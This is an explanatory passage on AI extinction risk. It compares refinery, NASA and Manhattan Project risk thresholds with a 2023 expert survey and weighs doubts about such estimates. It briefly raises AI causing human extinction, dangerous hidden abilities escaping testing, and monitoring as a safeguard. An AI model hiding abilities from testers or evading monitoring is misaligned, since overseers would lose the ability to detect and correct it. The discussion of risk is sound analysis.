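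In a review published by MIRI, an engineer estimates that well-run refineries allow each source of risk at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. But when an accident could kill people in nearby cities, industrial companies build several layers of protection and don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence.

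The engineer applies this standard to a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. He compares this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who decided to leave the project if the probability of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five percent is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

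The numbers are less persuasive than the principle because a refinery's engineers can use decades of accident records, while the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. The engineer acknowledges that the survey estimate covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out AI's benefits. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never be able to cause it or that monitoring will prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden ability exists. Despite these doubts, it isn't safe to wait for a disaster to find out.

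Researchers might learn some of the lessons from near misses instead of deaths, as Cooper's team did. But nobody knows whether the minor failures of current models have the same causes as a future catastrophe would.
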